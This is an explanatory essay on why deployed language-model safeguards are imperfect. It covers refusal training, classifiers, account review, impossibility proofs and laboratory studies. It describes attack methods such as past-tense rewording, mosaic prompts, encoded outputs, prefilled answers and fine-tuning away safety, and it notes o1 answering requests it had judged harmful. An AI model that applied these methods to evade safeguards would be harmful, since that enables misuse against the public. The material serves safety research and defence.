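# Imperfect safeguards in deployed language models and their place in preventing misuse

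## What the safeguards are and what the dispute is about

Large language models are computer programs that answer written requests with text, code and, increasingly, actions on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them as online services. Most people use them harmlessly, but a few ask for help with fraud, breaking into computer systems or making weapons. Deliberately using a model to cause harm is usually called misuse. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards, which are technical measures applied to the model or the service around it. Other defences, called societal controls, are outside the developer's reach. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, software makers can repair the flaws that hackers exploit, and the police can arrest people.

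Safeguards on language models sometimes fail, and developers admit it. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, a post about one of its most capable models, Anthropic concedes that its filters sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can trick them. The problem is not new to the field. Clifford noted in *Preventing AI Misuse* that users got round GPT-4's safeguards within 24 hours of its release, even though OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures. People disagree about how to respond. Some conclude that developers should build better safeguards and hold dangerous models back until they have them. Others conclude that the main defence should be something other than these safeguards.

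### What a harmful request meets

Suppose someone with an account at a large AI company asks for ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand money for the key. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses that its filters for Claude Fable 5 are meant to block in every case, so the safeguards should stop this request.

One obstacle to misuse is the model's own refusal training. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, the developer trains it further on examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, or on scores that people or other AI systems give to its answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes this training as the first line of defence, but too weak to prevent all misuse by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats the reliability of refusal training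 as an open question.

A model with refusal training sees the text of the conversation, but not who is typing or what that person will do with the answer. This hardly matters for ransomware, because the harmful purpose is clear from the request. It matters a great deal for phishing, the sending of deceptive emails that lure people into opening a harmful link or file. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses phishing as an example. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment is an ordinary email. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. The essay allows a few exceptions, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, where the content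 is harmful however it is used.

The request also has to pass safety classifiers. These are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model they protect, that check requests and responses and block the harmful ones. According to Anthropic, they run on every user request to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request, the service sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, which answers instead. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder use of classifiers, in which the system adds instructions mid-conversation to steer the model's response and stops the response altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

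Some classifiers read the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request, rather than the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* presents these as a promising alternative to text classifiers, which can add a good deal of delay and computation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added classifiers of this type with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse.

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. A low threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A harmless request that gets blocked, such as a network administrator asking for help installing a security patch, is a false positive. Anthropic deliberately accepts many false positives. It sets the threshold for Fable 5 so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls the range of probably harmless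 requests that this blocks a "safety margin", and made that margin much larger than for any earlier model.

The margin exists partly because classifiers, like the model, lack context. Companies pay professionals to attack their systems and report the holes, and these professionals' requests can look exactly like a criminal's. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and the text of a request can't establish either. So Anthropic expects to block this kind of work on Fable 5 for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Under such an arrangement, called vetted access, a developer gives a model's restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI has moved in the same direction, planning to open the advanced cybersecurity functions of its Astra model first to a small group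 of testers. Anderljung and Hazell had argued in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restrictions on access to some capabilities would probably become increasingly necessary as systems improved.

If the ransomware request gets past both the model and the classifiers, the user gets an answer, and the only remaining safeguard is later review. In one method, an AI system summarizes each interaction and then examines an account's summaries together. Anthropic says its version picks out users whose activity looks harmful, people review those users, and the company acts if they confirm a violation. This kind of review can find misuse that no check on a single request could, such as an influence campaign in which each message is innocuous on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. An analyst may have hundreds of queries to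 go on, and sometimes a finished attack that shows what they were for.

Reviewing conversations for misuse requires someone to keep records. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, reasoning that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, some of them using credentials stolen from business customers. Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and the alarms go to the customer's staff, who decide how to respond. Even with perfect records, review happens after the fact, so it can cut a campaign short but can't take back a program the user has already saved.

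The final penalty is usually a ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The first figure is not a count of misuse alone, because it also includes breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries the company serves. A banned user may try to open another account, which Anthropic has defences against, or may go to a competitor. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which presents a nonprofit's ranking of safeguards, treats switching between models as a central concern. An attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the safeguards of the least protected capable model the attacker can reach.

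Nearly all of this assumes that the developer runs the model. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, the developer has no accounts to ban or traffic to review. Clifford observed that users of such models can often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and cited a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several Llama models for under $200.

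A layered defence combines several safeguards so that one failure need not let harm through. A classifier may still catch a request that the model fails to refuse, and a user who gets past both may still lose the account. Developers usually claim only that this makes misuse harder. In a report on its safeguards against the most dangerous uses, Anthropic said its real-time defences "substantially increase the time and skill required" to extract harmful information.

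### Jailbreaks and reformulated requests

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model or its filters to allow what they were meant to block, but people disagree about what counts as one. In June 2026 a researcher published what he called a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it was not one. He had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, and the separate classifiers were still in place. For Anthropic, a true jailbreak would have to defeat those too and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Both usages are defensible, but they describe very different levels of danger, and a headline that announces a jailbreak may refer to either.

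A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe because a harmful project, unlike an embarrassing one-off toxic remark, takes many exchanges with the model and requires a method that keeps working. Whoever runs the test decides how many requests count as "most". FAR.AI sets the threshold at more than three quarters.

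Some ways past a safeguard require no special technique. One is a reformulated request, which somebody has reworded, split up or reframed so that it no longer resembles the requests the model learned to refuse. Similarly, a hotel clerk who has learned never to give out room numbers will refuse a caller who asks for one, but may well answer a florist who asks whether the flowers go to 412 or 414.

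Reformulation is a particular problem for layered defences because several layers may fail on the same wording. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions, from blunt to merely implied, and tested them on an openly available Google model. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the implied ones. Seven classifiers, some reading text and some reading internal signals, were also weaker on the softer wording. The best of them missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softer. Adding a second classifier helped very little when the pair had to meet the same limit on false positives. Karne tested open models and classifiers in a laboratory, and commercial services may do better, but the result is a reason not to multiply the layers' failure rates as if they were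 independent.

Researchers usually report such results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A person or, more often, another language model judges which answers are harmful. If the judge counts every non-refusal as a success, even vague or useless answers raise the rate, so the rate means little without a description of the judge.

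### Refusing plain requests and withstanding attack

It is tempting to test a model by asking it for harmful things and counting the refusals. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, explain why this isn't enough. They describe safety on plain requests and robustness to jailbreaks as "related but separate system properties", and their benchmark, which they built for the engineering consortium MLCommons, measures both on the same material. They took 264 harmful requests in eleven categories, put them to eight open-weight models as they stood, and then put them again under the disguise of known jailbreak techniques. The difference is what they call the resilience gap:

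resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The models gave unsafe answers more often under attack even in categories where they had seldom done so on plain requests, such as indiscriminate weapons. A buyer who looked only at the plain results would have had no warning of this increase.

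The gap was concentrated in the three smaller models, which had a mean gap of about 21 points. If each model counts equally in the overall average, the five larger ones had a mean gap close to zero, and three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. This may be real robustness, but Maple and colleagues also consider that the models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, that the automated graders may have erred, or that the models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The last possibility shows why neither score is enough on its own, since a system that does nothing would be perfectly safe by both measures but useless. The benchmark also leaves out attacks that unfold over several messages, and it provides little information about commercial services with classifiers and account checks around the model.

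### Uplift and marginal risk

An unsafe answer does not necessarily lead to harm. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with the other tools available, and it can be zero even when the answer is accurate and complete. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, using Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been considerable. The same finding would score zero for severity today because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

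The same comparison applies to the decision to release a model. The model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. This risk varies with the kind of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that they and their collaborators had found the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for fake intimate images of real people. Such findings become outdated quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI was saying that Astra, if it had suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them, with little human direction.

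Blocking a request prevents no harm if answering it wouldn't have made the user more able to cause harm, even if the safeguard blocks such requests reliably. The number of blocked requests is therefore not a measure of how much safeguards are worth, nor is the number of jailbreaks proof that safeguards are worthless.

### What "core" could mean

Whether safeguards are the core of misuse prevention depends on what "safeguards" means, and people on different sides of the dispute often use the word differently.

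It can mean the measure a developer should have in place before releasing a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes company frameworks of this type, which call for safeguards once tests suggest that a model could enable extreme harm if released without them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections against cyber misuse. Clifford had suggested earlier that sufficiently dangerous models should perhaps be delayed until prevention techniques were more reliable.

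It can also mean the measure that prevents the most harm in total. To test this, one would have to know what would have happened without the measure, and what the users it blocked went on to do by other means.

It can also mean the measure that should get the next million dollars or the next hundred engineers. Past success is a poor guide to this, because a safeguard may already stop most careless misuse and gain almost nothing from further work, while a neglected control elsewhere could improve a lot for the same money. The reverse may hold for a developer that has never installed defences its competitors already use.

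No one should sell a car without brakes, but that doesn't mean brakes prevent more deaths than seat belts and speed limits do, or that a government should spend its road safety money on better brakes. Similarly, one can insist on safeguards as a condition of releasing a language model and still think the next million in funding should go to DNA screening.

There are three broad positions on how to prevent misuse. The developers-first view relies mainly on the companies that build and run the models. FAR.AI expresses this view when it calls safeguards "the main barrier" between the most dangerous capabilities and the people who would misuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the society-first view, that defences against misuse "must primarily be located outside models", at the places where attackers use the output. The shared-layers view is that some interventions belong in the model and others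 in the system or setting around it, depending on the case. Cullen O'Keefe defended this view in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

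## Theory: why no refusal rule catches every harmful request

None of these positions depends on safeguards being perfect, and nobody claims that today's are. Several theorists have published proofs that better engineering could never make them perfect. Safeguards can still work without being perfect, and how much each proof shows about them depends on its assumptions. Some of these assumptions differ greatly from the conditions in which a commercial chatbot operates.

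### Why refusal training misses things

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) suggested, without offering a proof, that refusal training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because a developer trains one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims are compatible on most requests, but an attacker looks for a request where refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless, or writing something very unlikely to come next. The model sometimes answers such a request. Wei and colleagues thought the training objective itself was at fault, since the usual method of the time penalized a model for moving too far from its original state even while it was learning to refuse. A bigger model trained in the same way would have the same conflict.

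Mismatched generalization occurs because a model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore follow requests in many forms that its refusal examples never covered. Reformulated requests exploit this gap, in some cases just by changing the request to the past tense.

To test the idea, Wei and colleagues used the two failure modes to design attacks. They tried these, along with some already circulating online, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. For every one of 32 requests based on the developers' own safety testing, at least one of 28 attacks got an on-topic answer from each model. Those models are old and the success rates are out of date, but the comparisons between attacks are still useful. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack, so that they no longer discouraged a refusal, it stopped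 working entirely. Claude resisted every role-play attack, a type that Anthropic had apparently trained it against, but other attacks still worked on it. Some disguised requests failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, only because it couldn't understand them, while GPT-4 understood and answered them.

Wei and colleagues concluded from this last result that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called "safety-capability parity". This is awkward for developers because their classifiers are usually small.

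Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they couldn't see how the companies had trained their models. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy. Others have since taken up the idea. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, tests it by combining techniques that a model withstands one at a time. But this evidence is a pattern of failures under current training methods, and ruling out a better method requires a proof.

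### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, supplied one. They proved that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back, provided that the model is a blend of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the ill-behaved and well-behaved parts, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed anything. Refusal training makes α tiny. A prompt then shifts the weights, much as evidence shifts the odds between two suspects. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies the odds in its favour by a factor of roughly e^β, where β measures how easily one can tell the two parts apart from a single sentence.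 After n such sentences the odds are about αe^(βn), which reaches even odds when n is log(1/α)/β. The full theorem gives a somewhat longer prompt, of

n = (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences, as enough to bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad level that defines the ill-behaved part.

Because the prompt length in the theorem grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, making bad behaviour much rarer forces an attacker to write only slightly more. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 10, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. After about two sentences, the badly behaved part of the model is as likely as the well-behaved part. If further training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need less than one extra sentence. Having the model write several answers and releasing only the best-behaved one also helps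 little, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. A standing instruction to behave well, placed before every conversation, helps more because the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. The model's own early refusals in a conversation also help, because they count as evidence for the well-behaved part.

The theorem requires a model to have an ill-behaved part that stays bad whatever the prompt and differs measurably from the rest at every sentence. Real models don't divide this cleanly, and Wolf and colleagues had to use separately trained models as stand-ins for the parts in their experiments. A Llama chat model did start behaving badly after roughly the number of sentences they predicted, but the behaviours they tested, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, are attitudes. A prompt that brings out an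 attitude can't supply knowledge the model never had. If a model has no chance of producing some piece of dangerous information, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

Wolf and colleagues also saw a "silver lining" in their result. A better-trained model takes a longer prompt to make it misbehave, so a cap on prompt length might serve as a safeguard. This seems to me to overstate the protection a cap would give, because the formula gives a length that is enough for an attack to succeed, and a cleverer attacker may manage with a shorter prompt.

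### Judging text by its meaning

A developer who can't rely on the model's own refusals can add an external filter. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made three arguments against filters that judge text by its meaning.

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, shows that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has some property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and turn harmful only if the calculation ends, and no general method can tell whether it will end. Language models write programs, so no filter can sort every possible harmful program from every harmless one.

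Glukhov and colleagues concede that this doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) worked out when a filter can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any string, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. If output length is capped, there are only finitely many outputs, so an exact filter exists in principle as an enormous lookup table, but nobody has a general method for filling it in. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar theorem about filters that decide which programs an AI agent may run, and adds that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program.

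These limits apply to filters that must block every harmful output and allow every harmless one. A filter that blocks everything trivially meets the first requirement. Amer and colleagues also show that exact filtering is possible for harmful actions, as opposed to harmful text, if someone can list the actions in advance and a monitor can see and stop each one. For example, a monitor can stop an AI agent from deleting files without having to work out in advance whether the agent's program would ever do so.

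The second argument of Glukhov and colleagues does hold for outputs of limited length. A user can ask the model to write its answer in a code that the user can read but the filter can't decode. A filter based on meaning should block the coded answer too, because its content is still harmful. But any innocent-looking output stands for something forbidden under some code. Without information about which codes the user knows, the filter must therefore block everything or allow everything.

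The proof assumes a model that can apply any encoding without mistakes, which was optimistic in 2023, though Glukhov and colleagues expected models with access to programming tools to come closer. It also covers only filters that check the output. A filter that also checks the request may catch the encoding instructions, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't extend to that case. They didn't study classifiers that use a model's internal signals, although they doubted that anyone could guarantee that such classifiers were reliable.

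Their third argument is the most practical and needs no codes. Many harmful things consist of harmless parts. Someone who wants ransomware can ask for its components, each of which has ordinary uses, in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts. No filter that examines one conversation at a time can detect the whole, however well it assesses each part. In 2026 the trade publication CybersecAsia reported researchers' finding that a coding assistant refused most malicious requests made directly but complied with all of them when they were split into steps.

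A mosaic attack requires the user to know how the parts fit together, which may take a lot of knowledge. The smaller and more innocuous the pieces, the less uplift they give. At the extreme, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet has in some sense provided every dangerous document, but only to a reader who already knows the text. The attack is more useful to a competent programmer who wants to save time than to a novice who doesn't know what to ask for, unless the model will also explain the plan. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with controls on access and monitoring of users. Developers who monitor users may at least see several pieces of the mosaic together.

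### Filters weaker than the model

Even where an exact filter exists, it might take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can be exact.

The proof by Ball and colleagues uses cryptographic time-lock puzzles. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that nobody knows how to shorten. The attacker hides a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The model does enough computation to solve the puzzle, then follows the instruction. A filter that does too little computation to solve it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. Nor can the filter block every doubtful prompt, because the proof covers only filters that let innocent prompts through. The result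 depends on the assumption that such puzzles exist, which specialists widely believe but haven't proved.

Ball and colleagues constructed the models in the proof for that purpose, and they admit that these models may behave in contrived ways. An ordinary chatbot doesn't look for hidden puzzles to solve. The theorem shows that filters of this kind can't protect every possible model, but it leaves open whether they can protect the ones that companies sell. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. People had thought of the flaw as a theoretical curiosity. The warning is fair, but one case can't show how often theoretical weaknesses become practical ones.

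They prove a companion result for output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, they construct the definition of harm together with the model, so that no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Filtering outputs is simple when harm is easy to recognize, as they note, so the result matters more for something like a business plan with hidden consequences than for working instructions for a weapon.

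Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) told a general audience that systems of this kind can "never be completely safe". Ball and colleagues concluded more narrowly that filters outside the model can't provide safety on their own. Their conclusion gives some theoretical support to classifiers that read the model's internal signals. If the model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer, such a classifier may be able to use the result of that decoding. This is another example of the principle of safety-capability parity, in which a weaker guard can be proven to fail.

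### The NIST argument

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". According to the announcement, some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules. The proof extends Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

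The proof establishes less than was announced. In Vassilev's (2025) earlier version, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a "checker" accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He considers statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks. Many of these statements are true, because for any n there are only finitely many short programs but infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify one of them for a very large n. Then a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement that the checker accepts, and print the corresponding x. That program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. So there are true statements about blocked prompts that the checker can never verify.

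This is a sound way to reason about the limits of proof, and Vassilev credits it to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. But the unprovable truth concerns the length of the programs that can print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without a calculation of how short such a program could be. The policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. Vassilev gives no argument connecting the theorem to his claim that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That claim can't hold for every policy, since no prompt can evade a policy that blocks them all. His version for systems with a limit on prompt length uses the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

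The conclusion may still be true of every filter worth using, but mosaic prompts are a better reason to believe it than the proof is. NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating safeguards to block the ones found, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. He also notes that the proof contains no method attackers could use to find exploits.

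### What an attack costs

A combination lock is useful even though some combination opens it, because a thief has to find that combination before someone notices him. Similarly, a jailbreak can exist and still be hard to find. Wolf and colleagues do give a method for building their prompts, and those of Ball and colleagues are easy to make, but only against models that fit the assumptions. None of these results establishes how much effort it takes to find an attack on a real service with several safeguards, so outside testers have had to measure it.

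Amer and colleagues are careful about this. Their theorem counts strings that a filter must get wrong, and there can be infinitely many of those even if users almost never produce one. For any pattern of ordinary use, they prove, there exists a filter that lets nothing forbidden through and blocks harmless outputs as rarely as one likes. (No single method will construct such filters for every policy.) Ordinary use is the easy case, though. For a service with some attackers among its users, they give a lower limit on the harm to expect:

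expected harm per use ≥ a × s × L

Here a is the share of uses that come from attackers, s is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and L is the least harm that such an answer does. A filter that errs on one ordinary request in a million may still have a high s, because attackers don't send ordinary requests. The impossibility results concern only whether s can be zero, but lowering s from 0.9 to 0.0001 would prevent nearly all the harm in the formula. Among other defences, checking users' identities can reduce a, and screening DNA orders can reduce L.

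Repetition raises s. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. So even if a safeguard stops the attack 95% of the time, a patient attacker will probably beat it in an afternoon. Cutting the success rate to 0.5% still leaves the safeguard imperfect, but the chance of success within 20 tries falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs about 205 tries, roughly ten times as many, to get back to 64%.

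Independence is a strong assumption here. A 5% average might mean that every request gets through one time in 20, or that one request in 20 always gets through and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a failed request never works. Attackers can also learn from failures, which improves their later attempts. And a project may need more than one answer. If it needs ten, and the attacker makes 20 independent tries at each, the chance of getting each answer is 0.64 and the chance of getting all ten is 0.64^10, or about 1%. A universal jailbreak is therefore much more valuable than a single lucky success, because an attacker who has one doesn't have to rely on luck for each answer.

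Failed attempts also leave evidence that can get an attacker banned. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure carries a 10% risk that the developer bans the account, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is at most 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34%, however many times he tries.

Layered defence lowers p, by an amount that depends on whether the layers fail together. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through 1 in 1,000 if their failures are independent. If two of them always fail on the same attacks, the second of that pair adds nothing, and 1 in 100 gets through. Repeated attempts magnify the difference:

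| How three layers fail, each missing 10% | One attempt | At least one success in 20 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Two always together | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| All three always together | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Karne found that classifiers tend to weaken on the same soft wording as the model, so real systems fall somewhere between the first row and the last. This overlap also affects where a developer should spend money. Halving the miss rate of the two layers that fail together would reduce the leak from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, while replacing one of them with a layer that has the same miss rate but fails independently would reduce it to 1 in 1,000. Two text classifiers trained on similar examples are unlikely to fail independently, but account review has a better chance because it looks at many requests together.

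## Laboratory experiments on reworded requests

The formulas in the last section need the probability that an attempt succeeds. Laboratory experiments can supply this as an attack success rate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a very simple technique in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They checked whether models that refuse a harmful request also refuse a question about how people did the same thing in the past.

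### The past-tense experiment

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reworded 100 harmful requests from a public test set as questions about the past. The requests covered ten categories, and each got up to 20 attempts, with a new rewording each time. An attack on a request counted as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one answer unsafe. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 1% for direct requests and 88% for past-tense ones. Some of that rise comes from allowing 20 attempts, but a single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of the requests.

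They ran the same test on nine other models and repeated it with questions about the future:

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
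| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

These figures depend a good deal on the grader. With Llama-3 70B, a Meta model, as the grader, the past-tense rate was 65% on GPT-4o and 25% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The tries were clearly not independent. If every request had had the same 57% chance each time, five tries would have brought the attack's success rate on GPT-4o above 98%, but 12 of the 100 requests failed on all 20 tries. The attack worked on nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm for most models, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that the latter requests contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense.

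Questions about the future worked less well than questions about the past on every model. Refusal training examples may include more requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat a question about the past as harmless history. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A newer model was not necessarily safer. An older attack, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense questions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that developers patch the attacks they know about while the models remain vulnerable to new ones.

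They also tried to fix the problem by training GPT-3.5 Turbo further on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and then testing it on the other 50. The rest of the training material was ordinary conversations, included to keep the model from refusing everything. When refusals were 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of a set of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. When refusals were 2% of the mix, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still worked 24% of the time. A developer can therefore train a model to resist this rewording if it accepts more refusals of harmless requests, but it can't add examples of a rewording that nobody has thought of yet.

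The two o1 models in the table, which were added later, were early examples of models that reason at length before answering, and OpenAI had claimed large safety gains from this. The attack still worked on most requests, although the answers were often vaguer and some would have been little use to an attacker. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 88% is not an estimate for any current service. However, Karne's softly worded requests exposed a similar weakness in newer models in 2026.

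### Safety training in the first few words

Mismatched generalization explains why a model might not recognize a reworded request. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) identified a different weakness, in how a model refuses once it has learned to. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

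"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, with their versions from before safety training. Given the text of a harmful answer, the two versions of each model differed greatly in their predictions for the first few tokens and much less after that. The safety-trained Llama-2 began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96% of 330 harmful requests.

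Those openings do most of the work. The untrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to about 69% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short apology and refusal, that fell to about 2%, because text that begins by refusing rarely goes on to give the instructions. A simple product shows why training can stop there:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

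Training can make the whole product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, and little in the training process shrinks the others. People who write example refusals don't write answers that start to help and then break off. When developers train a model by scoring its own answers, a model that always refuses at once hardly ever produces a partly harmful answer for them to penalize.

The second factor matters once the model's answer begins without a refusal. Some services have let users write the start of the answer. The trained Llama-2 went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57% of the time when 40 were. Sampling many answers at random settings has a similar effect, because occasionally one starts without a refusal.

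Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six small steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in the first few tokens of its answers. This helps explain why stripping the safety training from Llama models is so cheap, as Clifford reported.

As one of two remedies, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmful, then switches to a refusal. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the answer already began with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40 tokens, while the model's score on ordinary instructions hardly changed. The success rate of an attack using computed strings of characters fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests.

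The other remedy limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's probabilities for the first five tokens of a response. It cut the success rate of the harmful-examples attack on Llama-2 from 88.9% to 4.6%. This helps a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on the company's own computers, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it without the limit.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal signals there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly those signals identified it as harmful. So a model that has begun to comply may still contain information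 that could be used to stop it.

Deeper training is a good defense against attacks that force a bad opening to the response. It may help less with past-tense questions, because a model that recognizes the harm may still answer. Summaries of o1's reasoning often described a request as potentially harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history.

### How graders inflate success rates

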